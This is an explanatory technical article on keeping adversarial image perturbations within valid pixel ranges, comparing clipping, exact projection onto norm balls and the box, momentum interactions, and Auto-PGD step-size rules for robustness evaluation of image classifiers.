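# Keeping Adversarial Examples Within Valid Input Ranges: Clipping, Projection, Penalties and Change of Variables

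## The box constraint and the optimisation problem behind an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that changes that are hard to see could make the image classifier AlexNet label pictures as ostriches, even though it had labelled the originals correctly. Researchers call a method for producing such inputs an attack, and a change to the model meant to stop it a defence.

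Most attacks use calculus to decide how to change an image. The classifier is a function that takes the image as a list of n numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one, and returns a score for each class. An attacker with white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters, can compute how fast each score would rise or fall if any one of the n numbers went up slightly. These rates form the gradient, which the attacker uses to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming that the attacker has white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everybody knows how it works.

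### Why a pixel at 1.2 is not an image

Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A value of 1.2 would correspond to 306, which an 8-bit file cannot store and a screen cannot display. The network can still compute an output for 1.2, just as it can for 0.7, and the gradient does not indicate where the valid range ends. An attacker who follows the gradient without enforcing that range can therefore produce an input that fools the model but is not a valid image.

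The requirement that every coordinate stay between 0 and 1 is called a box constraint because the valid inputs form a square for two pixels, a cube for three, and the set [0,1]ⁿ for n pixels. Attacks often run into these limits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, as "essentially binary". Most pixels therefore start at or near 0 or 1, where even a small change in one direction can make the value invalid.

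Mishandling the box constraint can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. If the attacker ignores the box, the search includes points outside it, and some of the "adversarial examples" it finds are not valid images. This makes the model look too weak. If the attacker enforces the box poorly, the search may stall and miss a valid adversarial example, so the model looks too strong. This second error is worse for anyone who plans to rely on the model.

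### Measuring the size of a change

"Altered slightly" needs a number. Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), and add the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0). The result is x′ = (1.2, 0.1, 0.2). Three norms are in common use:

- The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.

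The inputs within a distance ε of the original, under a given norm, form a norm ball, and ε is called the budget. An input in the ball can still lie outside the box. For example, the altered image above is inside the l2 ball of radius 0.5 but has a pixel at 1.2. An attack may return only inputs that are in both the ball and the box, and these inputs form the feasible set.

When an image has many pixels, the same change can have very different sizes in the three norms. Inception v3, a photograph classifier, takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers as input. Changing each one by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image allows, gives a change of 0.004 in l∞, about 2 in l2 and about 1,050 in l1. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then pushing every input by ε in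 the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε·m·n. For Inception's input size and ε = 1/255, this invisible change moves the score as much as taking about 1,050 inputs of average weight all the way from black to white. No norm accurately measures what people notice, though. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) declined to say which distance measure is best and built an attack for each of three.

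### Two ways to state the problem

A fixed-budget attack sets the size of the change in advance and does as much damage as possible within it:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Here y is the true class, p identifies the norm, and L is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Croce and Hein (2020) state the problem in this form, including the box, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote it with a single set of allowed perturbations, an l∞ ball, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their formula does not include the box, so anyone implementing the attack on images has to add it.

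A minimum-norm attack turns the question round and asks how small a change will do:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ₚ subject to the model misclassifying x′ and x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Szegedy and colleagues published this older formulation, including the box constraint, in 2013. Their attack is targeted because it requires a particular wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still uses essentially the same problem in its untargeted form.

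The minimum-norm and fixed-budget problems are closely related. If the nearest adversarial example to an image lies at distance 0.30, a fixed-budget attack has a solution for every budget from 0.30 upwards and for none below, so a single minimum-norm search gives an answer for all budgets. But nobody has a practical way to solve either problem exactly for networks of ordinary size. A search that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.35 proves that the true minimum is at most 0.35, but the minimum could still be 0.30. Scionis and colleagues stress that every such attack yields only an upper bound.

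### Cross-entropy and margin loss

The final layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Cross-entropy, the loss with which most classifiers train, is −log p_y, and fixed-budget attacks have often maximised the same quantity. Its gradient with respect to the input, as Croce and Hein write it out, is

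−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum over all classes i other than y

Each term is weighted by a probability, and these weights become tiny when the model is confident in the correct class. With two classes, if the correct logit leads by 20, both weights are about two billionths. If it leads by 110, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores both as exactly zero. The attacker then gets a gradient of zeros, which gives no direction for changing the input, even though the logits may still respond to every pixel.

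A margin loss avoids the softmax. In its untargeted form it is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, max zᵢ − z_y, which is positive exactly when the model errs. For a target class t, Carlini and Wagner minimise

f(x′) = max( max zᵢ − z_t, −κ ), with the inner maximum over all classes i other than t

With κ = 0, this function reaches zero once the logit of t is at least as large as all the others. A larger κ requires it to exceed them by at least κ. The gradient is the difference of two logit gradients, neither of which is multiplied by a weight that can shrink towards zero.

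Croce and Hein ran the same attack on 43 models, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss. On average, 54.84% of inputs kept their correct label with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss, so the choice of loss alone accounted for about four percentage points of apparent robustness. The margin loss's gradient still shrinks if a model's designer multiplies all logits by a small constant, so Croce and Hein proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which cancels any such constant.

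### The constant c

The minimum-norm problem contains an awkward constraint, because misclassification is a yes-or-no matter and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner moved it into the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The constant c sets the weight given to misclassification relative to distance. If c is very small, leaving the image unchanged minimises the objective. If c is very large, the first steps move towards the target class regardless of distance, and the search ends with a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more.

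They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, narrowing the interval by lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The search takes a lot of computation. Their comparison experiments used 20 rounds with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one adversarial example.

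The choice of loss also affects the choice of c. For a loss that Carlini and Wagner built from cross-entropy, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is then about half a million times too large by the end, so no single value works throughout. The margin loss changes far more evenly during the search.

Replacing the misclassification constraint with the term f, weighted by c, leaves the box as the only constraint. Szegedy and colleagues, who applied their constant to the distance instead, used box-constrained L-BFGS, which accepts such limits directly, unlike the optimisers most people use for neural networks.

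### Gradient descent, momentum and Adam

Plain gradient descent computes the gradient g of the objective at the current point and steps against it, x ← x − αg, where α is the step size. To maximise a loss, the attacker steps along the gradient instead. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step of this kind for the l∞ norm, moving every pixel up or down by the full budget ε according to the sign of the gradient.

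Momentum replaces the gradient g with a running average of gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g. The average reinforces directions that persist from step to step and cancels those that flip back and forth. With the usual β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about a third of its original weight.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every coordinate, one of the gradient and one of its square:

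m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

x ← x − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero. After one step, m is only 0.1g and v is only 0.001g², so Adam divides them by 0.1 and 0.001 to recover g and g². The divisors approach 1 in later steps. Without the correction, the first step would be about three times too long.

The gradient is in the numerator and its typical size is in the denominator, so scale mostly cancels, and a coordinate moves by at most roughly α whether its gradients are large or small. If the gradient stays at exactly zero, the coordinate stops moving once the averages have decayed. Carlini and Wagner tried all three optimisers and got adversarial examples of identical quality, but Adam found them much faster. According to the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), Adam remains one of the most commonly used optimisers in deep learning.

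Momentum and Adam store averages of past gradients, so if the attacker moves a pixel back to 1 between two steps, those averages still push it towards values outside the box.

### Success rate, distortion and robust accuracy

The success rate of an attack at budget ε is the share of inputs for which it finds an adversarial example at distance ε or less. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines as one minus the success rate. An input that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as a success at distance zero. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

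Distortion is the size of the change, usually reported as a mean or median over many images. It is the natural measure for minimum-norm attacks because, with no limit on the change, any competent attack should succeed every time, and the success rate does little to distinguish them. Carlini and Wagner say they average over successful attacks only, so a method that fails on the difficult images can show a smaller mean than one that solves them all. Papers also scale distortion differently. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their 0.065 for one MNIST network is an l2 distance of about 1.8 in the definition above.

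### Gradient masking

Attackers usually use a model's gradients to find adversarial examples, so a model can also resist an attack because its gradients are unhelpful, even though the adversarial examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that build a model without useful gradients. The gradients may be tiny, noisy or point the wrong way, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) adds that this can happen without the designer intending it.

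Gradient masking can occur even in networks with no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. On two of them, the gradient at the first step of a standard attack was exactly zero for all 500 filled-in bubbles in the test, because the softmax outputs had rounded to 1 and 0. Switching to a logit-based loss fixed this.

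The box constraint can produce the same symptom even when the model's gradients are good. If the attacker lets a pixel drift to 1.2 but clips it to 1 before passing it to the model, small changes to the unclipped value don't change the model's input, so the derivative for that pixel is zero. An attack that fails for this reason makes the model look more robust than it is.

Attack designers have five main ways of keeping to the box:

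- clip each pixel to the range after every step;
- project onto the norm ball and the box together, by finding the closest feasible point;
- use a solver that takes the box into account when it computes the step;
- leave the optimiser's variable free, and either clip inside the loss or add a penalty for leaving the range;
- write the image as a function of a new variable, such as a scaled tanh, whose values cannot leave the range.

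Carlini and Wagner compared three of these methods in 2016, but researchers still disagree about how close each one comes to the true minimum distance, whether readers can trust the resulting robust accuracy, and whether the gradient stays usable near the bounds, where many pixels start.

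## Clipping the input after every step

The simplest way to enforce the box constraint is to take a step as if the box were not there and then repair the result. Any pixel above 1 goes back to 1, any pixel below 0 goes back to 0, and the rest stay where they are. For a pixel value z,

clip(z) = min(max(z, 0), 1)

Clipping after every step takes two comparisons per pixel and has no settings to tune. The attacker computes every gradient at a valid image and can stop after any step with a valid image. If darkening a pixel that has reached 1 would raise the loss, a plain gradient step darkens it, because the gradient there is the model's real gradient.

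### Why clipping is a projection

A repair could in principle move the image further than it has to, but clipping does not. The Euclidean projection of a point z onto the box is the point u in [0,1]ⁿ that minimises

(u₁ − z₁)² + (u₂ − z₂)² + … + (uₙ − zₙ)²

Each term involves one pixel, and the box limits each pixel separately, so the terms can be minimised one at a time. If zᵢ is already between 0 and 1, the best choice is uᵢ = zᵢ, which makes the term zero. If zᵢ is 1.2, the term shrinks as uᵢ rises and is smallest at the upper limit, 1. If zᵢ is below 0, the same reasoning gives uᵢ = 0. Clipping sets each pixel to these values, so it gives the closest valid image.

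Multiplying each term by its own positive weight would not change the best value for any pixel. This is useful with Adam, which scales every coordinate differently. Clipping also never makes a change to a pixel larger, because the original pixel lies inside the range and moving an out-of-range value to the nearest bound brings it closer to the original.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method changes the image x to x′ = x + ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss at x. This raises the linear approximation of the loss, L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, as much as any change δ within the l∞ budget ε can. The formula Goodfellow and colleagues published does not include clipping. They used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where valid pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the formula as printed would make many digits invalid by lowering black pixels to −0.25 or raising white ones to 1.25. They reported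 that a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong at that budget.

Later versions of the fast gradient sign method differ on whether clipping is part of the attack. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, describes clipping to the input range as an option the user can switch on. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) includes clipping in the formula. Results reported for the fast gradient sign method in two papers can therefore come from different attacks.

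Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into many small ones and clipped after each. On the 0 to 255 scale, their clip replaces a pixel X′ of the altered image by

min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′))

where X is the same pixel in the original. This one expression keeps the pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. They moved each pixel by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 that is 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its budget. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the iterative attack fooled Inception v3 more often than the single step for budgets below 48.

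It is easy to clip the wrong quantity. The formula in Carlini and Wagner's summary of this attack clips the step α·sign(g) to size ε, instead of clipping the accumulated change. Since α is smaller than ε, that clip would never change the step, and the image could drift out of the ε-ball.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use the name, adds a random starting point. With the box included, it runs as follows:

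1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel, then clip to [0,1].
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value and to [0,1].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss. Croce and Hein's later results, below, show that the attack can still miss such points because of its step size.

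Some attackers avoid part of the clipping by choosing the step size in advance. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, point out that T steps of size ε/T can never leave the l∞ ball, but these steps can still leave the box of valid pixel values. With ε = 8 on the 8-bit scale, a pixel that starts at 250 can reach 258 in ten steps of 0.8, which is above the maximum of 255. The attack therefore still needs the clip to [0,1], however small the steps are.

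### The ball and the box become one interval

The fourth step of PGD clips twice, once for the ball and once for the box. For the l∞ norm, the two clips together are still an exact projection, in either order. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a general theorem about projections, but there is also a short direct proof.

Take one pixel with original value x and let δ be its change. The ball requires −ε ≤ δ ≤ ε. The box requires 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1, which is the same as −x ≤ δ ≤ 1 − x. Both hold exactly when

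max(−ε, −x) ≤ δ ≤ min(ε, 1 − x)

So the feasible set is one interval per pixel, and by the same argument as for the box, clipping each change to its own interval gives the closest feasible point.

Clipping a step's change w to the ball and the box, in either order, gives the same result as clipping it once to the intersection of the two intervals. Both intervals contain zero, because leaving the pixel unchanged is always allowed. If w is positive, only the upper limits matter, so either order gives the smallest of w, ε and 1 − x. If w is negative, only the lower limits matter, and the result is the largest of w, −ε and −x.

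For example, take a pixel at 250/255 and the common budget ε = 8/255. In units of 1/255, the ball allows changes from −8 to 8 and the box allows changes from −250 to 5. Together they allow changes from −8 to 5, so the pixel can take any value from 242 to 255. If a large step pushes the change to 14, clipping to the ball and the box in either order reduces it to 5. Clipping to the ball first gives 8, which clipping to the box then reduces to 5, while clipping to the box first gives 5, which is already inside the ball. A pixel that starts at pure white can only get darker, so half of its l∞ budget is unusable.

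Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) give a stronger reason to clip in l∞ attacks, proving in *Adversarial flows* that a sign step followed by a clip to the ball maximizes the linear approximation of the loss among all points in the ball and within one step of the current image. The proof carries over when the box is included. If a pixel's gradient is positive, the approximate loss rises with the pixel's value, so the best value is the highest one that the step size and the interval both allow, which is where the clip puts it. An attacker who uses only the current gradient therefore gains nothing by accounting for the constraints when choosing each step instead of clipping afterward. Neither this result nor the freedom to clip in any order holds in general for l2 balls, and l1 balls need more care too.

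### Carlini and Wagner's objection

Carlini and Wagner call clipping after every step "projected gradient descent" and apply it to the minimum-norm problem, which has a box constraint but no ball of fixed size. Most fast optimisers use more than the current gradient, and Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can work poorly with a complicated update rule such as momentum, because it changes the point from which the next iteration starts but not the optimiser's stored averages.

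The problem appears within two steps. Suppose an attacker maximises the loss using a stored velocity v, updating v ← 0.9v + g, where g is the gradient, and then moving the pixel by 0.1v. The pixel starts at 0.95. The first gradient is +1, but once the pixel is white the gradient becomes −0.5, so darkening it would increase the loss.

| Step | Gradient | Velocity | Pixel before the clip | Pixel after the clip |
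|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1.04 | 1 |

In the second step the gradient points back into the box, yet the pixel stays at 1. The clip cut the first move from 0.10 to 0.05, but the velocity is still based on the full 0.10. Without momentum, the second step would have taken the pixel to 0.95.

The delay can be longer if the velocity has built up. After many gradients of +1, it approaches 10. If the gradient then changes to −1 and stays there, the velocity remains positive for six more steps, and the pixel leaves the boundary only on the seventh. Adam's running average of gradients also keeps 0.9 of its old value at each step, so it takes equally long to change sign. Losing six steps is serious for a 10-step attack, but Carlini and Wagner's attack took 10,000 steps in each round of their search, so the delay would be trivial. That may be why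 clipping, even with Adam, gave about the same distortion as their preferred method when they used their best losses.

The same thing can happen at the edge of the l∞ ball, since the ball also sets a minimum and maximum value for each pixel. So the objection applies to PGD with momentum on every pixel, including those far from black and white.

Attackers still combine clipping with optimizers that use momentum. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), a study of attacks on software that reads text from images, clips to the l∞ ball and then to [0,1] after each Adam step. Its attack has to estimate gradients, and Adam's averaging reduces the noise in the estimates, which can outweigh the few steps lost to clipping. Dong and colleagues' momentum attack won both attack competitions at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. Its examples, built on Inception v3, fooled a different network,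 Inception v4, 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% without momentum. Both versions always succeeded on Inception v3 itself. These results are little help in judging the objection, though, because the attack used steps of size ε/T, where T is the number of steps. No pixel could reach the edge of the ball before the last step, and only pixels near black or white could reach the limits of the valid range.

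### Momentum that remembers only real moves

The problem in the example comes from storing the velocity separately. Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, point out that the standard momentum method for constrained problems does not do this. It uses the difference between the last two clipped images:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + αg + μ(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here μ sets the weight of the previous move. The version with a stored velocity gives the same steps only when there are no constraints. In the example, the pixel actually moved by 0.05 in the first step, so the second step takes it to 1 − 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.995, and it leaves the upper bound immediately, though slowly. If the pixel had already spent two steps at 1, the previous move would be zero and the gradient alone would determine the next step.

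Croce and Hein use a similar rule in Auto-PGD, their version of PGD that sets its own step size. Writing P for the projection onto the feasible set and η for the step size, they compute

z = P( xₖ + ηg )

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

For l∞ attacks, g is the sign of the gradient. Every difference in the second line is between two feasible points, so no movement beyond the box carries over into the next step. The sum can still land outside the box, so the method projects a second time. With the gradients from the example and η = 0.1, the second step gives 1 − 0.0375 + 0.0125 = 0.975.

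This answers the objection for momentum. Adam is harder to fix this way because an off-the-shelf implementation keeps its averages internally and has no access to the clipped positions.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Sign steps of fixed size can also make a pixel oscillate around its best value. If the best value is 0.50 and the attack has reached 0.45 with a step of 0.1, the pixel moves to 0.55, back to 0.45, and so on indefinitely. Clipping doesn't prevent this because the pixel is far from the limits of the valid range, so the attack has to reduce the step size.

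Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is as wide as the whole l∞ ball. The first step therefore sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its interval. The attack then checks its progress at fixed points, which come closer together towards the end. With a budget of 100 iterations they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

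- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best point found so far. If the step size is halved at all eight checkpoints, it ends at ε/128. The user only has to choose the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. On 43 models trained to resist l∞ attacks, Auto-PGD found more adversarial examples than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with their rescaled margin loss. The fixed-step version that most often did best used momentum and a step of ε/4. Compared with that version, Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy by 0.84 percentage points with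 cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with the rescaled one. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on models with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

The fixed-step versions with momentum used the same momentum rule as Auto-PGD. The gain of one to two points therefore comes from the step sizes and the restarts, and the experiment does not measure how much a stored velocity would have weakened the attack.

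Other attacks shrink the step on a schedule. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) combines a stored velocity with sign steps whose size decreases along a cosine curve, and it clips after each step. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) drop the sign function and divide each coordinate of the velocity by its typical recent size, much as Adam does with gradients. Their attack, AdaMI, also clips after every step. They prove that it converges on convex problems, so a stored velocity need not prevent a clipped attack from converging, but the proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

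### Keeping the best image

An attacker can also limit the damage from bad steps by saving the best image found so far. In a fixed-budget attack this is the image with the highest loss, and in a minimum-norm attack it is the one that fools the model with the smallest change to the original. A pixel held at the limit of the valid range for a few steps then slows the attack, but it cannot make the final result worse than the best image already found.

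Clipping after every step can still make the attack fail if the iterations run out. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for up to 500 iterations on 88 small photographs and up to 1,000 on 85 larger ones, and recorded when each run reached its highest loss. The number of iterations this took varied widely between images. The default limit in AutoAttack, the package of attacks that includes Auto-PGD, often stopped the search too early, and even their own longer limits were not always enough.

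## Projecting onto the norm ball and the box together

For the l∞ norm, clipping to the ball and the box in either order gives the closest feasible point, but for the l1 and l2 norms, projecting onto one and then the other often doesn't. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) argue that l1 attacks were too weak because their designers had neglected this. In their view, the attacker should choose each step for the intersection of the ball and the box, then project exactly onto that intersection. Earlier l1 versions of PGD chose each step for the ball alone, projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box.

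Most of the ball can lie outside the box. For an image with three pixels, the l1 ball is an octahedron centred on the original image. If all three pixels are black or white, each can move in only one direction, so at most one of the octahedron's eight equal parts lies inside the box. With n such pixels, at most 1/2ⁿ of the ball lies inside the box.

The same is true of the other norms, but l1 attacks also have much larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, Croce and Hein use an l1 budget of 12, while the standard budgets are 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. An l1 ball of radius 12 contains points where a single pixel value has changed by 12, although the box limits any change to 1. In an l2 ball of radius 0.5, no pixel value can change by more than 0.5, so a mid-grey pixel cannot leave the box.

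### Ball first or box first in l2

If a change w is longer than the budget ε, the attacker projects it onto the l2 ball by multiplying every coordinate by ε/‖w‖₂, which shortens w without changing its direction.

Suppose two pixels have values x = (0.9, 0.5), the proposed change is (0.6, 0.4) and the l2 budget is 0.4. The box lets the first pixel rise by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.5.

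| Method | Resulting change | l2 size | Distance from the proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.100, 0.222) | 0.243 | 0.531 |
| Box, then ball | (0.097, 0.388) | 0.400 | 0.503 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.387) | 0.400 | 0.500 |

Projecting onto the ball first gives (0.333, 0.222). Clipping then cuts the first pixel's change to 0.1 and leaves the second pixel's at 0.222, although the ball would now allow a larger one. Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.4), which is slightly too long. Scaling it down to fit the ball changes it little, but unnecessarily leaves the first pixel just short of white.

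Liang and colleagues prove that neither order of clipping and scaling gives the exact projection in general, but that both always give a feasible point. If the attacker clips last, the clip can only make each pixel's change smaller, so the result stays inside the ball. If the attacker scales last, every pixel moves part of the way back to its original value, and all the values along that path are valid.

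They also report that clipping first is "a much better approximation" in practice. This is probably because scaling brings the clipped change to exactly ε if it still exceeds the budget, which uses the whole budget, and if it doesn't exceed the budget, the clipped change is already the exact projection. Projecting onto the ball first guarantees neither result.

Still, projecting onto the ball first sometimes gives a closer result than clipping first. With two mid-grey pixels, a proposed change of (1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.6, projecting first gives a result 0.55 from the proposed change, compared with 0.58 for clipping first. The exact projection is 0.53 away.

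An attacker doesn't have to settle for either order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derived the exact projection for both norms. For l2, the change δ to each pixel is

δᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + λ), clipped to the interval from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ

The number λ sets how strongly the method penalises the size of the change. For a given λ, the method minimises (δᵢ − wᵢ)² + λδᵢ² for each pixel separately. This is a parabola with its lowest point at wᵢ/(1 + λ), so clipping that value to the pixel's allowed range gives the best choice within the range, as it does for the box alone. Raising λ makes the changes smaller. If clipping alone brings the change within budget, λ is zero. Otherwise the attacker finds λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval until the squared changes add up to ε².

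The search for λ takes the clipping into account. In the example, projecting onto the ball alone divides both changes by 1.80, while the exact method divides them by only 1.03 because clipping to the box has already removed most of the excess.

### The same problem in l1

Projection onto the l1 ball reduces the size of every pixel's change by the same amount λ, and a pixel whose change is smaller than λ goes back to its original value.

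The same proposed change to the same pixels, (0.6, 0.4), has an l1 norm of 1.0. With an l1 budget of 0.5, projecting onto the ball subtracts 0.25 from each pixel's change and gives (0.35, 0.15). Clipping to the box then reduces this to (0.1, 0.15), which uses 0.25, or half the budget. The exact projection, (0.1, 0.4), uses the whole budget and puts the second pixel at 0.9 instead of 0.65.

Here clipping alone happens to give the exact answer, because the clipped change fits the budget precisely. If the budget is 0.4, all three methods differ:

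- Ball, then box gives (0.1, 0.1) and uses half the budget.
- Box, then ball gives (0.05, 0.35) and uses all of it.
- Exact projection gives (0.1, 0.3) and also uses all of it.

So clipping first doesn't completely solve the problem in l1 either. It uses the whole budget but moves the first pixel back from white, when it should have taken the full 0.1 from the second pixel.

### Computing the exact l1 projection

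Croce and Hein begin by removing the signs. The closest feasible point never moves a pixel in the opposite direction to the proposed change, so only the size of each move is unknown. Let aᵢ be the size of the proposed change to pixel i and let rᵢ be the room in that direction, which is 1 − xᵢ for a pixel getting lighter and xᵢ for one getting darker. The problem is then to choose sizes sᵢ that

minimise (a₁ − s₁)² + … + (aₙ − sₙ)² subject to s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ rᵢ

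Only the budget connects the pixels. As in l2, the method replaces it with a price λ, and each pixel then has its own solution:

sᵢ = max( 0, min( aᵢ − λ, rᵢ ) )

If these sizes add up to at most ε at λ = 0, they are the solution. Otherwise, λ must increase until they add up to exactly ε.

The total falls in straight-line segments as λ rises. If the box limits a pixel, the pixel's change stays at rᵢ until λ reaches aᵢ − rᵢ, then shrinks linearly to zero at λ = aᵢ. Each pixel therefore contributes two values of λ at which the slope of the total changes. The algorithm sorts these 2n values and goes through them in order until the total drops to the budget. The total is linear in that last segment, so solving one linear equation gives λ.

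In the example with a budget of 0.4, the sizes at λ = 0 are 0.1 and 0.4, so their total is 0.1 over budget. The first pixel doesn't start to shrink until λ = 0.5, so at first only the second shrinks and the total is 0.5 − λ. This equals the budget at λ = 0.1.

Sorting is the slowest part, so the running time grows as n log n, the same as for the standard projection onto the l1 ball alone. For a CIFAR-10 image the algorithm sorts 6,144 numbers, which takes very little time compared with running a neural network and computing its gradient, so speed is a weak reason to keep the approximation. Wang and colleagues had published the formula two years earlier, using bisection to find λ. Croce and Hein learned of that work only after a conference had accepted their paper.

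### The part of the feasible set that ball-then-box hides

Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection is always at least as far from the original image, in l1 distance, as the point that ball-then-box gives. It is strictly farther if the proposed change exceeds the budget, its projection onto the ball falls outside the box, and either of these conditions holds:

- the exact projection uses the whole budget;
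- the proposed change moves at least one pixel to a new value that is still valid.

If the exact projection uses the whole budget, its result lies at distance ε. Projecting onto the ball first also gives a point at distance ε, but the clip that follows removes whatever lies outside the box, so the final distance is below ε. If the exact projection doesn't use the whole budget, λ is zero and every pixel with a valid proposed value keeps its full change, whereas projecting onto the ball first shrinks that change.

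They describe the effect as hiding part of the feasible set from the attack. The attack can still reach every feasible image, because both methods leave feasible points unchanged. But attacks usually take steps that overshoot the feasible set, and ball-then-box then tends to move the image into the interior, while the images that maximise the loss mostly lie on the boundary.

In a simulation, Croce and Hein drew random images, took steps that changed different numbers of pixel values, and projected the results both ways. When a step changed fewer than 50 values, projecting onto the ball and then the box gave points far inside the ball on average, while the exact projection gave points on its surface. SLIDE, an l1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, changes the 1% of values with the largest gradients. On CIFAR-10 that is 31 values, few enough for the approximation to do badly.

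### How the box spreads out the steepest step

The box also changes which step an attacker should take. Suppose the attacker wants the change that most increases the linear approximation of the loss within a given l1 budget. Without the box, the best step puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest gradient, because changing any other pixel by the same amount increases the approximation less. With a budget of 12, that pixel would change by 12.

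With the box in place, the attacker ranks the pixels by the size of their gradients and moves each in turn as far as the box allows, in the direction that helps the attack, until the budget runs out. Suppose the gradient in the example is (3, 1) and the budget is 0.5. The best step raises the first pixel by 0.1, to white, and spends the remaining 0.4 on the second. An attacker who ignored the box would spend all 0.5 on the first pixel, and clipping would remove 0.4 of it.

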